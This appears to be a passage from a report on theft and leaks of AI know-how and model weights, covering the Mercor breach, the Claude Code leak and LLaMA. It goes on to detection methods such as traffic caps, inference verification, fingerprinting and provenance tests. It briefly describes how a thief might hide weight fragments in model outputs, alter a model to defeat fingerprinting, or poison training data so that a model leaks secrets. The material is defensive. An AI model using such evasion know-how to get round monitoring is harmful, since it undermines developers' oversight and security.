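Companies also decide which suspected thefts to make public. When Google first questioned Ding, it got a signed statement and closed the case without calling the FBI. An employer that believes it has recovered its documents may prefer to avoid a trial, which would draw attention to its weak security and might expose more of its secrets.

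Court cases are a poor guide to how much a thief gained, because prosecutors don't have to prove it. Chhabria upheld Ding's theft convictions on evidence of what Ding took and whom he meant to benefit, although Ding's lawyers said he had never used the material. Ding's restitution doesn't measure the value of the secrets either, because restitution compensates a victim for losses and Google still had its technology.

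Because the FBI intervened when Zhisuan had three staff and a slide deck, nobody will find out whether it could have turned Google's documents into a working platform. Kao and Tadepalli found no measurable loss to companies when the thief failed to deliver anything. Ding took more than 2,000 pages of secrets, but based on the evidence at his trial, the harm to Google may have been closer to that of a failed theft.

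## Breaches and leaks of training data, code and weights

Insiders usually take secrets for themselves or for one new employer. Material that hackers steal or a company publishes by mistake can reach many people at once, and outsiders can sometimes see how those people use it.

### The breach at Mercor

Mercor is a San Francisco company that recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to write and check training data for AI developers. Its clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Because Mercor does this work for several competitors, one breach may expose information about all of them.

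The attackers got in through LiteLLM, a free software package that connects applications to AI services. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says two malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes on 24 March 2026. They were designed to collect passwords and access keys from any computer that installed them. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) says the intruder had access to some of the company's systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data.

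On 30 March, an extortion gang called Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen 4 TB of data from Mercor, and the company confirmed a breach the next day. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) gives the gang's breakdown: 939 GB of source code, a 211 GB user database, and 3 TB of video interviews and identity documents. More than three quarters of the data therefore concerned the people Mercor recruits. The source code was for Mercor's own platform and would not have shown how its clients train their models.

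The breakdown doesn't mention labelling protocols (the instructions that tell experts how to write or grade examples) or the rules for selecting examples. Such documents could have been among the other files. The gang published samples that appeared to include support tickets and messages from Mercor's internal chat (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Staff might well discuss a client's instructions in either.

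Labelling guides would also take up almost no space. A hundred guides of 50 pages each, at 3 KB a page, would come to 15 MB, or about four millionths of the 4 TB the gang claimed to have. That figure, which Mercor has not confirmed, is therefore a poor measure of how much know-how leaked.

### What Mercor's clients lost

In early April, The Next Web, drawing on a Wired report, wrote that the breach might have exposed clients' labelling protocols, data selection criteria and training strategies. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, written soon afterwards, says it was unclear how much labelled data or how many "process secrets" had leaked.

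Mercor announced the end of its investigation on 25 June. Mercor (2026) called the effect on customer information "very limited", because many customers have the experts work on the customers' own platforms. It shared its findings with each customer privately. The explanation is plausible, since instructions that stayed on a customer's computers wouldn't have been on Mercor's, though Mercor has an interest in playing down the damage. The limited information that did leak may still have included valuable guides.

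Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely and didn't publicly explain why. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether its training data had leaked, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). In June, Mercor said that all frontier laboratories had increased their work with it over the previous few months. Two weeks later, the headline of Dina's *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (2026) said that Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach. Both statements could be true if Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier laboratory, but neither company has clarified this.

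Mercor kept growing after the breach. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation*, reports that its annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June and that investors valued it at $20 billion in November, twice its valuation a year earlier. Its clients evidently still wanted its data. This demand doesn't show that they lost nothing in the breach, because leaving Mercor wouldn't have made a leaked secret confidential again.

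### Whether competitors used the stolen data

Someone was allegedly offering the data for $1 million, without exclusive rights. Kannegieter points out that Mercor pays its experts more than $1.5 million a day, so the price would be a bargain if the files included work from a large share of its projects, though nobody has shown that they did. The price may also be low because know-how is hard to sell to strangers.

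Kannegieter expected developers close behind the frontier, especially in China, to try to get the data. By early December 2026, nobody had publicly reported that any of them had bought or trained on it. A buyer's model might become somewhat better at legal or medical work, but so might the model of a company that hired its own lawyers and doctors. Even an expert who examined the model would have trouble telling the two cases apart.

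Chinese AI developers may soon be able to get some of the same benefit lawfully. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year and hopes to win clients including Chinese AI developers. Mercor's staff have learned from years of work with American laboratories how to organise experts and turn their judgement into training data. A new client would be paying partly for that experience, even if Mercor kept every existing client's files confidential.

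The only apparent use of the stolen material was by people who wanted to use a model rather than build one. Halborn, a security company, links the Mercor breach to a group of outsiders who used Claude Mythos Preview without permission in April, apparently after working out from leaked details how to reach it. Anthropic could still cut off the group's access to the machines running the model, which it could not do to a thief with a copy of the weights.

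### The intrusion into OpenAI's forum

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole know-how from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of the New York Times article that revealed the intrusion. SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* adds that, according to the company, the hacker didn't access source code or customer data either.

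*OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that OpenAI told its staff about the hack of its internal forum at a company meeting in April 2023 and also informed its board. OpenAI didn't tell the public or the FBI, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and that it believed the hacker was a private individual with no known link to a foreign government. The public found out on 4 July 2024, about 15 months after the staff did, and only because two people familiar with the incident spoke to a newspaper.

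OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture, size and training method from the report it published with the model in March 2023, so the forum may have contained details that competitors wanted. Nobody has publicly said which discussions the hacker read, or reported that the material was sold or used in a product.

By July 2024 it would have been very hard to trace the damage. Other companies had released models as good as the original GPT-4, and if methods became three times as efficient each year, the best ones were about four times as efficient as in April 2023. Whatever the hacker learned was probably either out of date or known to several developers by other means. Any rival using the same ideas had also had time to discover them independently.

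The breach also helps explain why Aschenbrenner thought security for secrets was underrated. He was working at OpenAI at the time, and Fortune (2024) reports that he later sent the board a memo about the breach, warning that the company wasn't doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. When he published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, a month before the breach became public, he had evidence of weak security that his readers lacked. The breach doesn't, however, support his estimate of what the secrets were worth to a thief.

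### The Claude Code leak

Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code in the same week as the Mercor breach. Claude Code is a program that runs on a programmer's computer and uses Anthropic's models to write and edit software. Companies normally scramble the code of such a program before releasing it, but version 2.1.88 included a file that let anyone recover the original. The security researcher Chaofan Shou found the file on 31 March and posted about it on X, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026).

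The file exposed more than 512,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 files, as The Hacker News (2026) reports. Within hours, people had copied all of it to several public pages on GitHub. Anthropic quickly removed the original, but users had already made more than 40,000 copies, according to *Inside Claude Code*. The company blamed human error in packaging the release and said no sensitive customer data had leaked.

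This was product code, not the software that trains Claude. NDTV reports that it included the program's interface, the agent's architecture, internal tools and unreleased features, but no model weights. In RAND's classification it belongs with inference and deployment insights, because it helps people get more work out of an existing model. Someone who copied the code would still need a model to connect it to, and it wouldn't help them train one.

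Competitors could learn from the agent's design and from the unreleased features, which revealed some of Anthropic's plans. But Anthropic had been sending every customer a scrambled version of the same program, so a determined rival could already have worked out much of how it functioned. The leak probably saved such a rival some work. The leaked code would also become outdated, since Anthropic updates the program often.

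The 40,000 copies show how fast code can spread when it is small and public. The file that exposed the code was 60 MB, about 1/26,000 the size of Kimi K3's weights, and copying a project on GitHub takes one click. Most people who copied the code may never have read it. A competitor's engineers could also have read it online without making a copy, and if their product later improved, nobody outside that competitor could tell whether the leak was the reason.

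Anthropic had made a similar mistake days earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had left close to 3,000 files publicly accessible, including a draft announcement that described Mythos as a powerful new model with unprecedented cybersecurity risks. Rivals learned that such a model existed but not how to make one. Knowing that a model exists can still help other developers, as Cottier found with GPT-3, because it shows them what is achievable. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview itself in April, so rivals got this information only a little early.

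### LLaMA's weights and its recipe

The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA models is the best natural comparison between weights and know-how, because the public got the weights and a description of the recipe within about a week of each other. On 24 February Meta announced four language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion parameters. Its paper described the architecture, the main training settings and the data mix, which came entirely from public sources. Meta didn't release the prepared dataset or the training code, and researchers had to apply for the weights. On 3 March someone posted a link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, that let anyone download the weights.

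Some people used the weights, while others followed the published recipe:

| Date in 2023 | What people did | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, released software that ran the smallest model on a laptop | Weights |
| 13 March | Stanford researchers announced Alpaca, a version trained to follow instructions | Weights |
| 30 March | A group led from Berkeley announced Vicuna, a chatbot based on the 13-billion-parameter model | Weights |
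| 17 April | The RedPajama project released a rebuilt training dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens | Recipe |
| 7 June | The OpenLLaMA project finished its own 7-billion-parameter model, trained on that dataset | Recipe |

People were running the weights on ordinary computers a week after the leak. Alpaca cost less than $600 to make, most of it for 52,000 examples that the team generated with an OpenAI model. The recipe took about 15 weeks to yield a finished model comparable to Meta's smallest, and the OpenLLaMA project never went beyond 13 billion parameters. People who downloaded the weights of Meta's largest model avoided the entire cost of training it, which Meta reported as about a million chip-hours, or $2 million at $2 an hour.

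Once the RedPajama project had used the recipe to rebuild LLaMA's training dataset, other developers could train models with different designs on it. MosaicML, an American start-up, included parts of it in the training data for MPT-7B, which it released in May. Developers could keep using the data after LLaMA itself was out of date, which is what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mean by a generative advantage.

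The comparison has some limits. The Stanford team had permission to use the weights, so Alpaca would probably have appeared without the leak. It's impossible to say how much of the later work depended on the leak, since Meta was also approving many other researchers then. RedPajama and OpenLLaMA did not have Meta's prepared dataset and training code, so a thief who took those and had enough chips might have been faster. LLaMA's raw data was public, but a thief with the recipe for a current closed model might need private data or synthetic data that was expensive to make.

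Meta asked websites to take down copies of LLaMA's weights, but too many people already had them. In July 2023 it released Llama 2 for anyone to download and for most companies to use commercially. Other developers have since released far stronger models in the same way, so a leak of a model like LLaMA would hardly matter now. A leak of a closed model would matter only to the extent that the model was better than the best one already free to download.

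Open releases have also changed how quickly people could use a leaked model. Programmers now have well-tested software for running and fine-tuning very large models, and most of that software didn't exist when LLaMA leaked. But holding a file the size of Kimi K3's in memory would take at least 20 data-centre chips with 80 GB each. Companies and research groups could probably start work on the day of the leak, while most of the hobbyists who ran LLaMA on laptops would have to rent machines or wait for someone to make a smaller version.

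### No confirmed theft from a leading closed model

By early December 2026 nobody had publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights. The nearest case is the leak of a model made by the French developer Mistral. In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model with 70 billion parameters to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. People who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's closed models. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked it. He said it was an old model that Mistral had built on Llama 2. Users soon published modified versions.

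The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. Mistral's leak became known because someone published the file. A government that stole a model to use privately would have no reason to publish it, and the victim might not disclose the theft even if it noticed. The intrusion into OpenAI's forum stayed out of the news for more than a year, although the whole staff knew about it.

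| Incident | What escaped | When the public learned of it | Reported use by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights | At once | Software for laptops within a week, then many modified models |
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Staff discussions | About 15 months after the staff | None |
| Mistral, 2024 | Weights of an old model | Within days | Modified models |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Product code | Within hours | Thousands of copies, and study of the design |
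| Mercor, 2026 | Personal data, possibly clients' know-how | Within a week | Apparently, unauthorised use of Mythos Preview |

Both leaks of weights had visible effects within days, partly because the people who modified the models wanted credit and usually named the model they had started from. Anyone could download the result and compare it with the original. Know-how can have an effect without leaving anything for outsiders to compare. If a rival read OpenAI's forum posts in 2023 and changed one training run because of them, the only visible result would be a slightly better model, and its developer would have good reason to credit its own researchers.

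How long a leak or theft goes unnoticed depends on whether the material is published, as well as on what kind of material it is. The Claude Code leak became public within hours because the code was on an open website, while stolen weights that a thief keeps private could go unnoticed for as long as a stolen forum post. But the thief needs many chips for as long as they want to use the weights, whereas an engineer who has understood a stolen idea no longer needs the document.

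## Which thefts can be detected

An AI developer can detect a theft while the material is leaving, after it has gone, or when the recipient uses it. The developer has a chance to stop the loss only in the first case. Later detection can still expose the thief before more is stolen, and the developer learns what a rival may now have.

Theft of weights is easier to detect than theft of know-how at all three moments. Theft of know-how is easier to detect when someone copies a document than when an engineer carries the idea in their head, because the document passes through computers that the developer can monitor.

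| Moment | Weights | Documents and code | Ideas in memory or conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| While leaving | Good chance, if the company limits outgoing traffic | Some chance, among many false alarms | Almost none |
| Afterwards | Short logs, because few people read the whole file | Long logs that mostly show normal work | No log |
| In use | Good chance if outsiders can question the model, almost none if they can't | Small | Almost none |

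### While the material is leaving

Large weight files are harder to steal unnoticed. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB over the network, whatever method they used. RAND assumed in 2024 that the weights of frontier models would keep growing, which would make their theft easier to monitor or prevent. An architecture, by contrast, could leave "in the mind of an engineer".

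Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. They restrict how fast data can flow out of the systems that hold the weights, and security software can block traffic that looks unusual. The company called these controls preliminary and expected to lower the limits until even a thief who had broken into much of the rest of its network would find it very hard to take the weights before someone noticed.

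Whether an owner can detect a theft depends heavily on how much data is stolen. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider a 1 TB model whose owner sends out about 1,000 GB of data a day. A thief who took over all of that traffic would need about one day to remove the weights, but customers would get no answers that day, so the owner would notice quickly. If the owner also capped traffic from the machines that hold the weights at 10 GB a day, which is enough for more than a billion words of text, removing the weights would take about 100 days.

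| Material | Size | Using all 1,000 GB a day | Under a cap of 10 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 TB | 1 day | 100 days |
| Document | 5 MB | 0.4 seconds | 43 seconds |
| Idea explained in a 30-minute conversation | About 25 KB if typed out | 30 minutes, off the network | 30 minutes, off the network |

The cap gives the owner more than three months to notice the theft of the weights. The delay also makes the weights less valuable when they arrive. On the illustrative figures used earlier, a thief's own models would overtake a stolen model that starts ten times ahead of them in about ten months, and the transfer would take a third of that time. The document uses only one two-thousandth of a day's allowance, so no workable cap would stop its theft.

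A thief might try to hide pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers to customers. Rinberg and colleagues propose a check in which a separate, trusted computer reruns the same requests. A model picks each word partly at random, but with the same random numbers the trusted computer can calculate which words the model should have picked. Answers that differ too much from this prediction trigger an alarm. The researchers estimate that the check would stretch the one-day theft to more than 200 days. They tested it on models of up to 30 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest ones in use. In October 2026 Anthropic reported building a prototype with a similar purpose, which checks that its systems' answers come from a particular set of weights.

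An alarm is useful only if somebody responds in time, so Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, want the cap built into hardware, where it would limit even a theft that nobody had noticed. Their draft, which sets out protection against the most capable states, assumes that a model is much larger than the output that has to leave the protected machines. A small model of 30 GB would get out in three days under the cap in the example. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests a partial remedy. Text compresses far better than weights do, so an owner that compresses its models' answers can set a lower cap without cutting customers off.

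Under the draft's hardware cap, each protected group of machines would have to sit in one building, and staff would have to carry larger transfers between buildings on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Weights could also leave on the storage devices, which a limit on network traffic doesn't cover.

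Under the draft, most research stays outside these tightly capped areas because researchers need to move code and results around. Its protection comes instead from cutting the whole research network off from the internet and vetting staff. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible for it within one to two years. By October it had run some of its work in prototype isolated networks, and it planned to isolate some of the systems that run its models.

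Companies can also watch for sensitive documents as they leave. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend labelling files by sensitivity and using software to check outgoing transfers for labelled material. They place these measures at the third of their five security levels, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and ordinary insiders. The approach can work, since Google's software flagged some of Linwei Ding's uploads, but employees move documents around all day, so most alarms will be false.

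As an invented example, suppose 1,000 employees each send 50 files a day, and five of them each leak one secret file a month. If monitoring software wrongly flags one harmless file in 1,000, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms in a month of 20 working days. Even if it catches all five leaks, only about one alarm in 200 will be real. Employees rarely have a reason to send a terabyte outside the company, so an alarm about weights is much easier to take seriously.

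### After the material has gone

After a theft, investigators' main evidence is usually an access log, a record of which account opened or copied a file and when. Logs are most informative for weights, because few people and programs need to read a whole weight file and an unexpected reader stands out. Anthropic also requires two people to authorise access to its weights, so a thief inside the company must recruit or deceive a colleague, who may later become a witness.

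This advantage shrinks if copies of the weights are stored in many places. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that many cloud data centres hold Claude's weights and that Anthropic probably doesn't have tamper-proof access logs in them. Anthropic has said that it applies the same protections in every cloud environment it uses. Outsiders can't check either claim. A log is good evidence only if the thief can't edit it, which is harder to guarantee on another company's machines.

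The log for a research document may list hundreds of legitimate readers. Behavioural monitoring software is meant to pick out the suspicious ones. It builds a profile of each employee's normal activity, such as which projects they work on, how much they download and at what hours, and flags large changes. It could flag an engineer who suddenly copies files from several unrelated teams. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want companies to divide secrets into compartments partly because repeated copying from several compartments to one place is a clear warning sign.

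Behavioural monitoring is much less effective against people who steal material they already use in their work. A researcher who opens 40 pages about the data mix could be preparing for the next training run or for a job interview with a rival, and the access log would look the same. The log also doesn't show what the researcher remembered or whom they told. Conversations leave no log unless someone records them, and a company that recorded all its technical meetings would create another valuable target for thieves.

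Detecting a theft also requires someone to read the logs. Google's logs had recorded Ding's uploads long before investigators reviewed them. Anthropic wants to close this kind of gap by January 2027. It plans to keep a central record of all its critical AI development and have AI models search it for worrying behaviour by staff or other models, a goal it calls "eyes on everything". If it succeeds, the company should find copied files much sooner, but it still won't detect know-how that an engineer shares in a private conversation.

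The canary trap, an older technique, can identify someone who leaks secrets. The owner gives different people slightly different false details and waits to see which version turns up elsewhere. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include canary traps at their fourth level, among the defences against state intelligence services. The trap works only if the owner eventually sees what leaked, and a rival that uses a secret privately has no reason to reveal it. False details in research documents could also mislead the company's own staff.

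### When the recipient uses stolen weights

An owner that missed the theft may still recognise its model when somebody else puts it on the market. Investigators can use model fingerprinting to look for behaviour that a copied model keeps even after the thief has fine-tuned it. If the suspect model's weights are public, they can compare them directly with the owner's. More often, they can only ask the suspect model questions and study its answers.

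Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test whether one model derives from another by giving both the same random snippets of text and counting how often they predict the same next token. Unrelated models often agree too, so the researchers also compare the suspect model with several unrelated control models. If the suspect agrees with its supposed parent significantly more often than with any of the controls, the test reports that one derives from the other.

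One test of whether models are related was tried on more than 600 public models, none with more than 4 billion parameters. Between 90 and 95 per cent of the relationships it reported were real, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the real ones. Similar training data can make unrelated models look related, and heavy retraining can hide a real connection.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests for copying by looking for shared mistakes. Two students who give the same right answers may both know the subject, but the same odd mistakes suggest copying. The test starts with multiple-choice questions that the original model gets wrong. It keeps those where the model strongly prefers the same wrong option in whatever order the options appear, and where unrelated models rarely choose that option. An investigator then puts these questions to the suspect model.

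One demonstration tested whether two models gave the same answers as a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. On 40 selected questions, a fine-tuned version of the original matched it 39 times, while a separately trained Qwen model matched it 10 times. On 40 random questions, they matched it 32 and 21 times, a much less useful difference for detecting copies.

The published error rates are good for a test that needs only questions and answers:

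| Test | Tried on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues, 2025 | More than 600 models | Found 80–90% of real relationships; 90–95% of reported ones were real |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 770 pairs of models | Found 87.8% of related pairs, with false alarms for 1% of unrelated pairs |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026, with varied prompts and settings | 1,260 pairs | Found 93.5%, with false alarms for 1% |

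A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is low when testing one suspect model but high when searching the whole market. If five of 1,000 models were stolen copies, the 2026 test would find about four of them and wrongly flag about ten others. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this with a method that sets a limit on the error in advance and returns a short list of likely relatives. In one trial with two true relatives among 50 candidates, the lists included both relatives 96 per cent of the time and averaged 2.1 models.

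A match does not prove theft. The owner would also have to rule out that both models descend from the same public model, or that one learned from the other's answers through distillation. *TokenPrint* (2026), which compares models' answers to 250 factual questions, is meant to help investigators search for related models. It does not claim to identify the exact source, because answers alone can't do so reliably.

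Owners can get stronger evidence by preparing for a theft. They can train a model to give unlikely answers to secret questions, then ask a suspected copy the same questions. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) found that about ten questions were enough to separate models marked this way from unmarked ones fairly well, in a trial that included marked models with further training and 14 unmarked public models. An unusual, deliberately planted answer is also harder to explain away than a general resemblance.

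All these tests have two weaknesses against a serious thief. First, Nikolić and colleagues assume that nobody has altered the suspect model to defeat the test, as do Zhang and colleagues, but a thief who expects an investigation has good reason to alter it. Second, the tests require access to the suspect model. The victim has no such access if an intelligence service runs the stolen model on its own computers, or if a company uses it only to generate training data. Fingerprinting therefore mainly discourages thieves from selling or publishing a model.

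### Why a stolen recipe rarely marks a model

Fingerprinting works because a copied model starts from the original's weights. A developer that steals only the recipe trains its own model from random weights, usually on somewhat different data, and ends up with different weights and different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues count two models as unrelated unless one derives from the other, even if their architectures or training are similar. Even a perfect version of their test would therefore classify a model built entirely from a stolen recipe as unrelated to the original.

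The quality of the finished model is also poor evidence of theft, because a larger budget produces a somewhat better model, as does a better data mix or a more stable training procedure.

Some kinds of know-how should leave more evidence. Copied code may contain the original programmers' mistakes or comments, which investigators can find if they obtain the code, as AMSC's engineers did. A model trained on stolen data might repeat an invented fact that the owner planted in it. But these traces identify only particular files, and a thief who understands a method can avoid leaving them by writing new code and preparing new data.

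Even when a rival clearly uses the same method, it can plausibly say that its own researchers discovered the method. Independent discovery happens quickly in AI. DeepSeek, for example, matched OpenAI's o1 in 130 days. This defence will become even more believable as AI agents speed up rediscovery.

Failing the *Stemma* test is much stronger evidence of theft than using a secret method. Suppose an owner thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival stole from it. If the rival's model then fails the test, and the owner can rule out an innocent connection, the published error rates imply that the chance is about 82 per cent. Suppose instead that the rival starts using the owner's secret method. If a thief would certainly have used the method, and an innocent rival had an even chance of finding it independently in the time available, the owner's estimate rises only to about 10 per cent. To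 make a convincing case, the owner needs evidence of the copying itself, which may not exist if the idea was passed on in conversation.

### What RAND's experts feared

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked specialists which ways of stealing algorithmic insights worried them most. Twenty experts took part in a workshop in May 2025, ten in San Francisco and ten through written assessments. The researchers also interviewed eight experts. Participants judged whether attackers at five levels of ability, from amateurs with $1,000 to the most capable states, could carry out each type of attack, and how well defences would work.

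The resulting list has 44 types of attack. The researchers took 38 from RAND's earlier study of weights and added six specific to insights:

- former employees who pass on what they know
- conversations designed to draw out secrets
- watching or listening from outside a building
- hidden cameras or microphones inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- tampering with training data so that a model later leaks secrets

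The first five involve things that people see, hear or remember. None requires a large transfer over the company's network, and several may leave no entry in its logs. So the specialists mostly added kinds of theft that the usual monitoring tools can't detect.

Participants consistently ranked human intelligence as the most serious threat. The term covers bribery, blackmail, seduction, planted job candidates and employees who say too much without realising it. Participants also thought even amateurs could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems. Such attacks depend more on the victim's carelessness than on the attacker's skill.

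The sample was small, at twenty people, and their backgrounds may have affected the ranking. Three specialised in human intelligence attacks, while only one listed AI research as an area of expertise. Backgrounds clearly affected answers to other questions. Some experts from conventional cybersecurity doubted that defences such as soundproofed rooms were worth the money, but most of those from intelligence thought them essential against states.

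The results are also judgements about what attackers could do. The researchers didn't count thefts, so a high rating doesn't mean that an attack is common. They also didn't estimate how much damage the theft of a particular insight would cause. Their findings support the view that know-how is harder to guard than weights and that its theft is harder to notice, but they don't show which loss would be worse.

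### Why known cases can't give a rate

A count of all actual thefts would be better evidence than a workshop, but the only known cases are those that somebody detected and disclosed. Nobody knows what share of each kind of theft these cases represent, so they can't be used to determine whether thieves take know-how more often than weights.

No theft of a leading closed model's weights has been confirmed, but how strongly this suggests that none has happened depends on how likely a victim is to notice a theft and make it public. If the chance were 50 per cent, three thefts would all stay secret one time in eight. If it were 90 per cent, the lack of a confirmed case would be strong evidence that three thefts hadn't happened. The higher figure may be about right for thieves who publish or sell a model, but it could be far too high for a state that keeps the model private.

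The record also overrepresents people who copied files relative to those who talked to a rival, because monitoring software tracks files. The average delay before detection in known cases is too short, because it leaves out thefts that nobody has discovered yet.

Governments know of some attacks that the public doesn't. For its 2024 study, RAND normally looked for published evidence that an attack had succeeded somewhere. It found none for a few advanced methods used by states, and included them because several experts testified that real cases existed. Readers can't check that testimony, but it suggests that the public record is least complete for the most capable thieves.

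Changes in the number of known cases are just as hard to interpret. If Anthropic's central monitoring works, it may discover more thefts in 2027 than in 2026 even if employees steal less. Reporting rules will also affect the count. Anthropic's proposed framework for regulating advanced AI (2026) lists the unauthorised removal of a model's weights as a critical safety incident. If governments required companies to report stolen weights but not stolen methods, official figures could make theft of weights look more common than theft of methods even if it wasn't.

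## What company rules and laws protect

Aschenbrenner's claim that protecting secrets is underrated can be tested against what AI companies and governments have committed in writing to protect. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each publish a safety framework that sets out which dangerous abilities they look for in their models and what precautions they take. Where these frameworks deal with theft, they concentrate on weights.

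### Three company frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists dangerous abilities and recommends precautions for each. Its precautions against theft all concern model weights. If a model could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends protecting its weights from opportunistic thieves. If a model could help create new weapons of that kind or automate AI research, Anthropic recommends security roughly at RAND's fourth level for weights, which should stop most hacking by states.

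These are recommendations to the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow them if its competitors don't. It plans to keep its own protections at least as strong as those it introduced in May 2025. That month it decided that those protections need not stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. It reasoned that the weapons risk came from many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than from theft. That may be right about weapons, but sophisticated insiders are also the people best placed to take know-how.

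Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also uses RAND's levels for weights. For models that could greatly help with weapons, cyberattacks or mass manipulation, Google recommends "2+", which is RAND's level 2 with added defences against insiders and well-funded criminals. It recommends level 3 once a model has substantially accelerated AI development, and level 4 once a model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI.

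Google stops at level 3 for acceleration because it expects the speed-up to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone", so stolen weights would be worth less to a thief. This reasoning implies that know-how is valuable, but Google uses it only to justify lighter protection for weights and doesn't set a security level for the workflows.

OpenAI takes a broader view of what needs protecting, but gives less detail about the threat. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* gives model weights, training data and customer data as examples of critical assets, but doesn't mention training methods or code. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights and requires several people to approve access to them. It also screens staff and watches for unusual activity to guard against insiders. It doesn't say how capable an outside attacker its defences should withstand. *OpenAI rewrote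 its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of another OpenAI document, had asked the company to specify this.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the thresholds at which OpenAI requires extra safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework after deciding that a forthcoming model might have reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

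| Company | Assets named in its framework | Security level | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Weights | About RAND level 4 for the most dangerous models, as a recommendation to the industry | From small groups to leading states |
| Google | Weights | 2+, 3 or 4, depending on the model's abilities | Insiders and well-funded criminals at 2+, stronger attackers above it |
| OpenAI | Weights, training data, customer data | None stated | Insiders; outsiders not ranked |

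These documents emphasize weights partly because they deal with catastrophes, such as a small group using a model to make a biological weapon. Such a group could use stolen weights but not a stolen training recipe. Google notes that other considerations may lead it to protect a model more strictly than its framework requires. Omitting know-how is harder to justify for models that automate AI research, because the danger there is that a well-equipped rival will advance too quickly, and stolen training methods could help it do so.

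### Signs that companies do guard know-how

Companies have a strong commercial reason to protect their methods, with or without a safety framework. In an early statement on security, Anthropic called for protecting advanced models, their weights "and the research that feeds into them". In October 2024, it described plans to compartmentalize sensitive material, including training techniques and numerical settings, to monitor access to "high value IP", and to sweep its offices for hidden surveillance devices.

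Weights would still get stricter protection than training methods. Staff would need a colleague's approval for temporary access to weights, while their role would determine which training techniques they could see. This is partly because researchers would get little done if they needed approval every time they looked at a numerical setting.

More recent changes also show concern about know-how. Anthropic aims to have strengthened its internal systems by July 2027 against attempts to compromise model training as well as weights. Its July 2026 policy lets it remove training methods and trade secrets from the risk reports it publishes. It used to share the complete reports with all staff who held its regular clearance, but now promises to share them with at least 200 employees. It explained that some information was sensitive enough to restrict to smaller groups, especially as the company grew.

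Anthropic also removed evidence from METR's November 2026 assessment because it might speed up competitors. Google's software for detecting confidential documents flagged some of Ding's uploads. Companies therefore value know-how more than their frameworks suggest. But their public promises about it are weaker, so outsiders have less to hold them to.

A company's commercial interests may also differ from a government's interests. A developer loses sales if a direct competitor steals its methods, but it may lose little if a foreign military laboratory does. It would have less reason to pay for protection against the laboratory, even if the laboratory's theft did more harm to its country.

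### RAND's levels for protecting know-how

RAND's 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to describe what protecting know-how would take. It sets out five insight security levels. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it and is designed to stop a more capable attacker. The levels also build on RAND's earlier security levels for model weights, so a company first secures its models to a suitable level and then adds measures to protect its know-how.

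| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's resources, at most | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Intrusion detection |
| 2 | Individual professional hackers | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Sharing research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff |
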